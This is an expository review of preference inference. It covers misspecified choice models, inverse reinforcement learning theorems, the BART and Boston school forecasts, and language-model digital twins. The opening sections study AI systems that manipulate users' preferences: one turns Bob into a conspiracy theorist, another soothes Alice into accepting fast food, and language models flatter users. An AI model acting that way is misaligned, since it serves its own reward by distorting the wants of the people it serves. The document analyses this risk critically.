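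In their main example, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob material about conspiracy theories. In his original state he objects, and values each showing at −100. But the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Inaction counts as zero, and a system that always shows the material has a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

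Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system. Here is what six of them recommend if Bob starts in his original state:

| Whose judgement counts | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | Never show the material |
| Bob as he is at each step, over three or more steps | Always show it |
| Bob as he is at the end | Show it, even if there is only one step |
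| Bob as he would have been without the system | Never show it |
| Bob as he is now, ignoring all later steps | Never show it |
| Every Bob there could be, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Never show it |

The seventh objective maximises satisfaction at each step but forbids any influence on Bob's preferences, so it also leaves him alone. The eighth relies on one privileged utility function, which somebody has to choose.

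Most of these objectives protect Bob here, but they cause problems in other cases. If he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, a system that judges by his initial preferences will keep him one, and even convert him again if he loses interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but hates it once he becomes one. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, at −10 per step by his later standards. A system that ignores the future will choose clickbait, which readers enjoy at first and later resent. Requiring that no possible self end up worse off avoids these harms, but it often permits the system only to do nothing.

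Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the utility functions and how every action changes them, so better data would not settle which Bob to trust. The numbers aren't enough to settle it either, because they could equally describe a child who dreads piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many parents would think that influence justified. Choosing between the selves requires a normative assumption, as separating wants from mistakes did for Armstrong and Mindermann.

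A theorem in the paper generalises Bob's case. It covers deterministic cases with two possible utility functions, where the person can't return to the first once the system has moved her to the second. Suppose the system maximises her satisfaction at each step, and she would be more satisfied on average in the long run after the change than she could ever be without it. If the system plans far enough ahead, every best strategy includes changing her utility function.

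This result is about incentives and doesn't measure how much any real system changes people. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models and clickbait in recommendations as documented examples of the behaviour they would expect. But people can enjoy flattery or click on a headline without any lasting change in their preferences, so these examples are weak evidence that the systems have changed what people want.

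### Why "exact" needs a date and a choice of self

Another example from the same paper is about Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A model that was exact on the day of her first request now predicts the wrong dinner. A model that is exact today predicts the right one, but it leaves out the instruction she gave in order to bind herself. (Preferences that people construct only when somebody asks can go out of date within minutes.)

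A fuller model could contain both of Alice's utility functions and how the assistant's actions affect her change from one to the other. Nothing in this section shows that such a model is impossible, and it would be enough to predict her orders. But the two functions can differ on what Alice wants, so anyone who uses the model to decide for her has to choose which date's preferences count. Regret also depends on this choice, since refusing the order may produce a lot of regret when measured by her current utility function and none when measured by her earlier one.

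Influence also makes accuracy a poor test of a model. Rummens and Cuypers mention a fatalist, the opposite of the contrarian, who does whatever a forecaster tells her she will do. She will drink tea or coffee, whichever he announces, so his success is no evidence of what she would otherwise have drunk. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. Its model would then predict her orders well, and she would sincerely approve of its service. Somebody would need a record of what Alice wanted when she first asked for help to tell whether the assistant had served those wants. They would also need an estimate of what she would want by now if she had never used it, to tell how far it had changed her.

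## How much a slightly wrong account of behaviour distorts inferred preferences

An approximate model still needs a choice rule, and the rule will be somewhat false. Freedman, Shah and Dragan expect this of nearly any model of human behaviour in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), citing a 2017 essay on the problem by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers an observer who knows nothing about the rule, but most modellers have one that is roughly right. They need to know whether a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the inferred utilities.

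Suppose the tenant follows the noisy-choice rule with β at 1, except that one time in ten she is tired and tosses a coin, which the agent doesn't know. She takes flat A over flat B 70.8 per cent of the time instead of 73.1, so he infers a gap of 0.89 points, close to the true gap of 1. She takes A over C 95 per cent of the time instead of 99.97, so he infers a gap of 2.9 points when the true gap is 8. More observations only make him surer of these wrong estimates. If C's landlord takes 200 euros off the rent, the agent will move her there, because he thinks the difference between the flats is worth 147 euros a month to her. It is worth 400, so she ends up 200 euros a month worse off.

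The same habit does little harm to one estimate but ruins the other, so a general answer has to specify which errors in the rule matter, and for which utilities.

### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. Both use the following quantities:

- θ is a number, or a list of numbers, that describes what the person wants. Its true value is θ*.
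- p(a | s, θ) is the true probability that a person with wants θ takes action a in situation s.
- q(a | s, θ) is the probability that the observer's assumed rule gives to the same action.
- θ′ is the observer's estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed actions most probable under q.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a measure of how badly q describes the person. For each action, take the logarithm of p ÷ q, then average these logarithms using the true probabilities p as weights. D is zero if the two rules agree and positive otherwise.

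The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal. Take any assumed rule q, any set of observed actions and any tolerance ε above zero, however small. Then there is a true rule p with D below ε in every situation and for every θ, under which the observed actions are the likeliest ones, and yet θ′ misses θ* by about half the range of possible values or more. (The paper states the result for the squared error, with a factor of one half. The factor should be a quarter, since an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half the range from anything in it.)

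Suppose the agent asks the tenant to weigh space against location on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that only space matters. She answers 0.98, and he concludes that she wants space. In fact she cares almost entirely about location, but she has an odd attraction to answers within a billionth of 0.98. That interval is so narrow that she lands in it only about once in a million answers, so his rule describes her almost perfectly, but the only answer he has is one of the exceptions.

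The proof relies on a quirk of this kind in every action in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice. That seems right, because nothing would make a real person's biases line up with the particular actions someone happened to record.

Their encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action and situation, the logarithm of the action's probability, drawn as a curve against θ, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c, a positive constant. Then:

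average of (θ′ − θ*)² ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average of D

The left side averages over possible data sets, while the right side averages over the situations the person actually gets into, with D calculated at her true wants θ*. Halving the average divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

The published proof drops a term on the grounds that divergences can't be negative, but the term as written isn't a divergence. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The observer's estimate θ′ minimises the average D. Because of the curvature, moving from θ′ to θ* raises the average D by at least (c ÷ 2) × (θ′ − θ*)². Since D is never negative, this increase can't be larger than the average D at θ*, and rearranging gives the theorem. The argument needs the condition to hold only for the assumed rule q, so a modeller can check it without knowing how people really behave.

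### What the condition demands

This means each action must be most probable in one region of θ and steadily less probable on either side of it. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never lead her to prefer vanilla.

They also describe a simple case where the condition fails. A person stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where moving up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move only if θ is at most 4 or at least 6. If she goes up, a low θ and a high θ both explain the move well, and a slight change in the assumed rule can switch the observer's estimate from one to the other.

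A model can also satisfy the condition but have a c too small for the guarantee to be useful. Let θ be the gap in the tenant's utility between two flats. Under the noisy-choice rule, the curvature is the probability of taking the first flat times the probability of taking the second. If the agent knows that the gap between A and B is at most 2 points either way, c is 0.105. The coin tossing produces a divergence of 0.0013, so the theorem limits the error to 0.16 points, and the actual error is 0.11. For A and C, the agent has to allow gaps of up to 8 points either way, and c falls to 0.0003. The divergence is 0.2, so the theorem limits the error to 35 points, even though the permitted gaps differ by at most 16 points.

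So the guarantee is strong for options the person wavers between and weak for options she almost never takes. A modeller can calculate c for the assumed rule, but the divergence is harder to find because it depends on what the person truly wants. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without noticing.

They also calculate an upper limit on the divergence for two familiar biases: the illusion of control, in which people underestimate how much depends on chance, and short-sightedness. In both cases the limit is proportional to the size of the bias, but the multiplier can be enormous. With the settings of their grid experiments (five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount rate of 0.98), the multiplier for misjudged chances is 75,000. The formulas show that the distortion disappears as the bias does,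 but they give very little information about a bias of ordinary size.

### Simulated agents and ten people landing a spacecraft

The experiments in the same paper were more reassuring than the formulas. In three small grids, simulated agents could head for a goal worth 3 points or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Thirty per cent of the time they slipped, moving in a direction they hadn't chosen, and they could get trapped in lava. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted. An observer inferred the goal's value by assuming that the agents' planning was noisy but otherwise optimal. The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, and a small divergence never produced a large error.

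Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, gave similar results. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly their engines pushed or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the game. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes they are skilled pilots will misjudge where the pad is. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the ten players together and treated it as the true human. They tried a range of assumed rules, from near-perfect piloting to the network itself. The closer the rule was to the network, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

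This is weaker evidence about people than it may look, because the observer had to find only a single number and every assumed rule in the series lay on a straight path towards the right one. Modellers who refine a choice rule don't know which changes will bring it closer to the truth, and they may correct one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

### Which errors leave the ranking intact

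A modeller may not need accurate utilities if the inferred ones still lead to the right choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly when they do, assuming unlimited data. It applies two tests to the inferred utilities, both based on plans that specify what to do in every situation. The weaker test is whether the inferred and true utilities make the same plans best, and the stronger is whether they rank all plans in the same order.

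| Rule the observer assumes | True rules that still give the right best plans | True rules that still give the right ranking of all plans |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Any rule that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Noisy choice with a different β |
| Perfect choice | No other rule | None, even if the assumption is true |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple description | The same rule with a different weight on the bonus |

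(The rule in the last row is known as maximal causal entropy.)

The noisy-choice rule does well on the weaker test. The tenant who sometimes tosses a coin still takes the better flat more often, so the agent learns which flat is best. The rule fails the stronger test when the options include gambles. Suppose the agent can reserve flat B for certain or enter a draw with an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C. On the tenant's true utilities, the draw is worth 8.4 points and B is worth 9. But the agent has inferred that C is only 2.9 points below A, when the true gap is 8, so it enters the draw.

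A wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future can lead a helper to choose the wrong plan. Suppose Ana values another episode at 1 and being rested tomorrow at 3, but at eleven at night she counts tomorrow at only 0.3 of its value. Rest is then worth 0.9 to her, so she watches slightly more often than not. An observer who believes she counts tomorrow at 0.9 of its value infers that she values being rested at only 1. A helper who plans with that figure and the same 0.9 discount compares 0.9 for rest with 1 for the episode, and leaves the television on. With her true value of 3, rest would have come to 2.7.

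Skalse and Abate prove that no standard rule is safe against a wrong discount rate, or against a wrong account of what actions lead to, except in trivial cases. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. But the proof counts any error in the best plans as a failure, and they don't establish how bad the plans are if the rate is only slightly off.

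In their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between the true and the inferred utilities, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to all forms of misspecification and aims to establish how much a modeller has to remove before the inferences become accurate.

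This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' optimism, because their experiments inferred one number that affected much of what the agent did. Skalse and Abate allow a separate utility for every step, and behaviour may hardly depend on some of these. If the tenant takes C once in 30,000 choices instead of once in 3,000, nobody is likely to notice, yet the inferred gap between A and C grows by 2.3 points. A model with few unknowns, all of which visibly affect behaviour, is therefore much less fragile than one with many.

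The theorems date from 2022 to 2024, but the rule they examine is still standard for learning from human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also relies on this rule for its guarantee that an observer can recover the utilities of people who are still finding out what they like. In 2022, an observer trying to infer a single number had little trouble with Lunar Lander pilots who were still learning.

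### Options the person never noticed

An observer who understands how someone chooses can still infer the wrong preferences if he is mistaken about which options she considered. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

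Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she values the cheap pack one point more or the flashy pack one point more. If it calculates as the estate agent did, it puts the probability that she prefers the flashy pack at 73 per cent after one purchase and more than 99.99 per cent after ten, even though she actually prefers the cheap one. If it had known that she saw only one pack, it would have stayed at 50 per cent, because taking the only option reveals nothing about her preference.

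Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes with routes through four grids, some of which crossed lava. The table gives the average value lost compared with a robot that knew which routes the person had considered, with 24 cases for each figure. (A negative figure means that the mistake happened to help.)

| Routes the robot assumes | Person considered the best route | Only the robot considered the best route |
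|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | 0.04 | Impossible |
| All of the person's, and others | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, and others | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median loss from a mistake was zero in every group, but one mistake in the last group lost 24.7 points. The person had chosen the least bad of several poor routes. That route could be the worst of those the robot considered, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava.

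A theorem in the paper explains why the small losses in the middle column largely cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse, the expected loss is zero. Shoppers don't satisfy these conditions. The peanut buyer would have chosen differently if she had seen both packs, and shoppers probably overlook items on a shelf more often than they consider items that aren't there.

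Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming the person had too many options, because that makes the worst kind of mistake rarer. But the peanut robot went wrong by assuming too many, so a robot following this advice would still need to ask the shopper what she saw.

### Two accounts of how people judge a clip

Developers often learn what people want by showing them two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. To interpret the answers, they have to assume how people judge a clip, and they usually assume that people add up the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes that people judge how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones.

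The two accounts disagree about a pair of clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the impact, so it contains no penalty and has the higher total reward. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, because its driver did the best thing possible.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people about a delivery van that had to reach its destination without hitting sheep. They had taught these people the dollar value of each event, so they knew the true rewards. The prediction error on judgements held back for testing was 0.62 for the usual account and 0.57 for theirs, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. This means that people's actual answers had a probability of roughly 54 per cent under the usual account and 57 per cent under theirs.

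That is a small difference in prediction, but it can make a large difference to what the developers learn. Suppose the van loses one point for every step until it arrives. Adding two points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the best plan is never to arrive. If the clips are equally long, the addition raises both totals by the same amount, so under the usual account the developers cannot tell from any number of judgements whether the van should hurry or drive around for ever. Under the rival account they can, because the addition changes which decisions are best.

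Both accounts led to nearly optimal driving with large samples of the human judgements, but the rival account did so more often with small samples. The usual account's results also relied on data that the researchers had collected specifically to improve its performance. Without those data, it did worse than driving at random.

### People who settle for nearly the best

The results so far depend on a rule that assigns a probability to every choice. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, assumes only that people never choose anything noticeably worse than the best. A person may choose option x from a menu if, for every option y on it,

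u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y)

where u is her utility function and δ(y) is a threshold, the largest shortfall from y that she will put up with. The observer knows neither u nor δ. But he does need a list of improvements so clear that nobody would pass them up for the original, such as an extra room for the same rent.

Suppose the tenant takes flat X when flat Z is also on offer. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers X to Z, because Z may be the better flat. But Z is the same as a third flat, Y, with an extra room at no extra cost, so she would never take Y when Z is available. Y's utility is therefore below Z's utility minus the threshold. X's utility is at least Z's utility minus the threshold, since she took X. So she strictly prefers X to Y, even though choosing X may have been a mistake. For example, this holds with utilities of 7 for X, 8.5 for Z and 6 for Y, and a threshold of 2.

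Dziewulski proves that, under mild technical conditions, some u and δ fit a person's choices if and only if these strict preferences never form a circle. He also proves that the method finds every strict preference the data imply. If neither the choices nor the list of clear improvements implies that she prefers X to Y, some utility function that fits the data ranks Y above X. The method produces a partial ranking, like the settled comparisons that an incomplete model keeps.

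The approach also gives a meaning to Afriat's index, which measures the contradictions in a shopper's purchases. An index of 0.95 fits a shopper who may overlook an improvement of up to about 5 per cent in everything she buys, but never a larger one.

We can therefore still infer strict preferences correctly when mistakes are small, whatever their pattern, and we don't need to estimate how common they are. Large mistakes can lead to false inferences. If the tenant tosses a coin and takes C over A, we would infer that she prefers C to every flat that is clearly worse than A. The peanut shopper's mistake, however, would be detectable. If the list of clear improvements includes "more peanuts for less money", her purchase implies that she prefers the flashy pack to itself. No utility function allows that, so the analyst learns that an assumption is false, though not which one.

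## How approximate models have done when tested on people

The guarantees for approximate models depend on how far the assumed choice rule is from the true one, which nobody can calculate for a real person. But researchers can fit a model to one set of choices and test how well it predicts another. If both sets come from the same people facing the same kind of options, a good score is only weak evidence of how the model will do elsewhere. The test is more informative when the second set involves different options, different people or a different kind of question.

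These tests measure prediction error, because nobody knows the participants' true utilities. Many also compare predicted and actual averages for a group, and a group's average is easier to predict than one person's choices.

### A new railway in San Francisco

In the early 1970s, engineers were building the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls wanting to test whether his version of the noisy-choice rule could forecast demand for a new way of travelling. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, forecast how they would get to work once the trains ran, and interviewed the same people again in 1975.

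The model can cover an unfamiliar option because it describes each way of travelling by its attributes, such as its cost, the walk to the stop and the wait. People's choices between cars and buses show how much weight they give each attribute. The forecaster then applies these weights to the railway's future costs, walks and waits.

| Journeys to work | Actual, 1975 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
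| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast had been that BART would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. It was loosely based on a "gravity model", which estimates the number of trips between two parts of a city from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden's forecast was off by a tenth of a percentage point, compared with almost nine points for the official one.

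The other forecasts in the table were less accurate. McFadden's team overestimated bus travel by 2.7 percentage points and underestimated driving alone by 4.1. McFadden writes that to some extent they were "right for the wrong reasons", since they had overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and so underestimated how much it mattered whether people could reach BART by car or bus. The model would therefore have been a poor guide to how many parking spaces the stations needed, even though its forecast of BART's share was nearly perfect.

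The test also concerned shares of a population, not which people would take the train. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), McFadden treats each person's choice as deterministic. The random part of his formula stands for what the analyst doesn't know about the person and the options. On this reading, a 6 per cent probability means that about 6 in 100 people with the same recorded characteristics take the train. A model that gave every commuter a 6.2 per cent chance would have matched BART's share exactly without distinguishing between commuters.

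### The red bus and the blue bus

As the duplicate flat showed, the same formula goes wrong when a new option closely resembles an old one. In a standard example from transport economics, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs from the blue one only in colour. The drivers have no reason to change, so we would expect 50 per cent to drive and 25 per cent to take each bus. But the noisy-choice rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, and it gives identical buses equal shares. It therefore predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, which would require a third of the drivers to switch to a bus.

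This defect may have affected the BART forecast, because a train is more like a bus than a car. If BART drew a larger proportion of bus passengers than of drivers, a model with fixed odds would predict too many people on buses and too few driving alone. McFadden's results contain both errors, but he doesn't blame the formula, and his team's mistake about walking could also have made them expect too many bus passengers.

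One repair, mixed logit, lets the weights differ from person to person. Suppose half of the commuters rate the car five points above any bus, and the other half rate any bus five points above the car. Each person still follows the noisy-choice rule with β at 1. Before the red bus is introduced, 50 per cent drive, and afterwards 49.5 per cent do, almost exactly as we would expect.

A town in which everybody is indifferent between car and bus would have had the same shares before the red bus arrived. An analyst who has only the daily totals of drivers and passengers can't tell which description of the town is right, however many days the totals cover. Forecasting a group's choices can therefore require data on individuals. Here, records of the same commuters over several days would quickly show which description is right, because nearly everyone in the divided town travels the same way each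 day.

### A new menu of schools in Boston

Each year, thousands of families in Boston rank the public schools they want for their children. Until 2013, the city had three zones for elementary schools, and a family could choose among the schools in its own zone, those within a mile of its home and a few others. Officials wanted to assign children to schools closer to home and asked the economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to forecast what families would do under the alternative plans. They published their predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before the reform took effect. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work* (2018) compared those predictions with what happened.

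Boston's rankings are unusually good evidence of what families want. The assignment works in rounds:

1. Each child applies to the first school on the family's list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the others.
3. The rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, which considers them together with those it has provisionally kept.
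4. The process ends when there are no new applications.

A family that lists a popular school first doesn't lose its chance at its second choice if the first school rejects the child. The family therefore gains nothing by misstating its ranking, and the city tells families this.

For a typical child applying to K1, the first of the two main entry grades, the reform removed sixteen schools from the family's menu, kept nine and added three. Pathak and Shi fitted the noisy-choice rule and mixed logit to rankings from before the reform. They also tried a much simpler rule that needed no fitting, in which families prefer schools in a better tier of test results and, within a tier, schools closer to home.

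In one of the two grades, the simple rule did as well as the choice models. The assumption that had failed was about who would apply, not what they would want. A forecast for a whole city needs both, and Pathak and Shi had predicted the applicants' characteristics badly. When they used the actual applicants' characteristics, the choice models did better than the simple rule at predicting both families' choices and the results officials cared about, such as how far children would travel and how many would be left without a place.

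Pathak and Shi then refitted the choice models to rankings from after the reform, and the predictions did not improve significantly. The old weights still predicted about as well as the new ones, even though the city had changed both the menu of schools and how it was presented. People's choices often depend on how options are presented, so this result is better than the laboratory experiments would lead us to expect. Mixed logit did no better here than the simpler formula, possibly because the data already recorded so much about each family, including the walking distance from its home to every school.

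The result shows that the distribution of preferences in the city remained stable, at least as far as it affected the outcomes Pathak and Shi were predicting. It does not show that any particular family's preferences stayed the same. Most children enter kindergarten only once, so the families who ranked schools after the reform were mostly not those whose rankings the researchers had used to fit the model.

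### Measuring error in a new domain

BART and Boston each tested a model once, which gives little idea of how large its error might be the next time. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a method that uses data from many domains to predict the error in a new one. They define three measures:

- **Transfer error** is the average error on data from the new domain when the model was fitted elsewhere.
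- **Normalised transfer error** divides that error by the smallest error that any of the methods under comparison achieves when fitted to the new domain's own data.
- **Transfer deterioration** divides it by the error that the same method achieves when fitted to the new domain's own data.

Suppose a model fitted to choices in Lyon misses the prices that people in Osaka put on lotteries by $6 on average. Refitted to the Osaka data, it misses them by $4, and the best available method misses them by $3. The transfer error is $6, the normalised transfer error is 2 (6/3) and the transfer deterioration is 1.5 (6/4). The first two numbers are useful for choosing a method without any data from Osaka. The third helps in deciding whether collecting data there is worthwhile. A method that does equally badly everywhere has a deterioration close to 1, so a low deterioration is not always a good sign.

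The normalised measure resembles an earlier one called completeness, by Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan. Completeness also compares a model with the best achievable prediction, but it adds a naive baseline:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) ÷ (baseline error − smallest achievable error)

If a naive guess misses the Osaka prices by $8, the refitted model's completeness is (8 − 4) ÷ (8 − 3), or 80 per cent. The baseline matters because a small error means little if a naive guess does nearly as well. The smallest achievable error is usually above zero because people differ and the same person's answers vary.

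To forecast the error in a domain that nobody has observed yet, Andrews and colleagues use the errors between domains already observed. Their data come from 44 groups of experimental subjects, which they call subject pools. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit the model to one pool and measure its error on another, for every ordered pair of different pools. This gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.
2. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles of these errors as the limits of the forecast interval.
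3. Imagine adding the new pool. There would then be 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors, and the 1,892 known ones would make up 95.6 per cent of them.
4. If the new pool comes from the same source as the others, the error we want to forecast is like a random draw from all 1,980. At least 95 per cent of 95.6 per cent, or 90.8 per cent, lie at or below the upper limit. By the same reasoning, at least 90.8 per cent lie at or above the lower limit, so the interval contains the new error with a probability of at least 81 per cent.

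This guarantee holds even if the model is false, but it requires data from many domains. Collecting more answers in each domain doesn't make up for having too few domains. The new domain must also be comparable with the old ones. This condition fails if, for example, researchers run their experiments only where they expect large effects.

Andrews and colleagues extend the method to new pools that come from a different source, provided the difference between the sources has a known limit. Suppose the new source makes any given set of data between half and twice as likely as the old source does. The analyst can then reweight the errors in the least favourable way, and the resulting interval still holds with at least 70 per cent probability.

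### New people and new lotteries

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two flexible machine-learning methods, using data on 44 pools of subjects from 14 papers. One paper contributed 30 of the pools, which came from different countries. In all 44 pools, subjects had stated the guaranteed amount of money that was worth the same to them as a lottery with two possible prizes.

One of the theories, expected utility, here uses a single number for a person's aversion to risk. The other, cumulative prospect theory, adds a distorted view of probabilities. It values a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise at

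w(p) × v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) × v(z₂)

where v turns money into value and w turns probabilities into weights. The version in the study has four adjustable numbers, two for v and two for w. Suppose v is simply the amount of money and w(p) = p^0.6 ÷ (p^0.6 + (1 − p)^0.6). A 5 per cent chance then gets a weight of about 15 per cent, so a 5 per cent chance of $100 is worth about $15 to the person instead of $5.

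A random forest, one of the flexible methods, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $40. Each tree predicts a typical answer for each group, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Kernel regression, another flexible method, predicts the answer for a lottery mainly from the answers for similar lotteries.

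When the researchers fitted and tested the methods within the same pool, the two flexible methods did slightly better. Both had a smaller error than either theory in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

The order changed when the researchers fitted each method to one pool and tested it on another. For prospect theory, the 81 per cent interval for the normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62, so in a bad case the model's error was about 2.6 times the smallest achievable one. For the random forest, the interval ran from 1.02 to 6.42. Both intervals start at 1.02, so the random forest often did well too, but its error was sometimes much larger than prospect theory's and rarely much smaller. The difference shrank but did not disappear when they fitted each method to three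 pools instead of one.

The forest seems to have transferred poorly because the lotteries differed between pools, rather than because the people did. A flexible method like the forest can pick up peculiarities of one group of people that do not hold for another, so Andrews and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the 30 pools from the international study. The people in these pools differed as before, but the lotteries were nearly the same. Subjects had priced the same 27 lotteries in 29 of the pools, and 23 of those lotteries in the other. With these pools, the intervals for the transfer error became almost identical for all the methods.

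So new lotteries were the main reason the random forest did worse than prospect theory. In an example from the paper, the subjects in one pool value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree that always predicts $3 both fit this answer exactly. If people elsewhere value the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. But if a new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10 per cent and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, expected utility predicts a little less than $11. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery always pays at least $10.

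The researchers could also predict fairly well how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory, using only the lotteries and not people's answers. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize had varied in the pool used for fitting. After fitting to one of the three pools where it had not, the forest's error was predicted to be 5.5 times that of prospect theory. After fitting to any other pool, the predicted ratio was 1.4. This is further evidence that the forest needed better coverage of the options.

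These results don't make prospect theory a good model of an individual, because the models predict one answer per lottery for an entire pool of people and are wrong about anyone who differs from the rest. An agent who wants to know what a particular tenant would pay also needs information about her.

### Simulating one person with a language model

Several research groups have tried to model a person's preferences by giving a language model a large amount of information about her and asking it to answer new questions as she would. The result is often called a digital twin. Since people don't always repeat their answers, researchers usually compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently the person answers the same questions twice.

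Early scores on this scale looked impressive. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier tests. In one, models built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people reached 85 per cent of those people's retest accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. In the other, by Toubia and colleagues, twins built from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions were 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the retest figure.

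Peng and colleagues invited participants from the second project back for 19 new studies, on subjects that included privacy, politics, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. A total of 1,784 people took part. On 164 outcomes registered in advance, the researchers compared people's answers with those of their twins. The twins were based on the people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

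| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the person, with answers from a language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They made a bigger improvement to the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. But a correlation of 0.2 is still weak, because a straight-line prediction with that correlation accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation between people.

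An example from the paper shows how twins can improve on one measure but not the other. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics both predict 3. Twins given all the information predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point.

### What 88 per cent of retest consistency is worth

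The twins' accuracy in the new studies, 74.8 per cent, is slightly higher than the 72 per cent in the earlier test, although Peng and colleagues call their results disappointing and the earlier ones sounded encouraging. Much of the contrast comes from how the results were scored. The earlier score of 88 per cent is the twins' accuracy divided by people's accuracy in repeating their own answers on a retest, which implies a retest accuracy of about 82 per cent. If people were equally consistent on the questions in the new studies, which nobody has measured, the full twins would reach 91 per cent of retest accuracy, a language model told nothing about the person would reach 90 per cent, and random answers would reach 77 per cent.

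On the completeness measure, with the same assumed ceiling of 82 per cent, the full twins achieve roughly 60 per cent of the possible improvement over random answers, but about a sixth of the possible improvement over the uninformed language model. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to collect 500 answers from each person.

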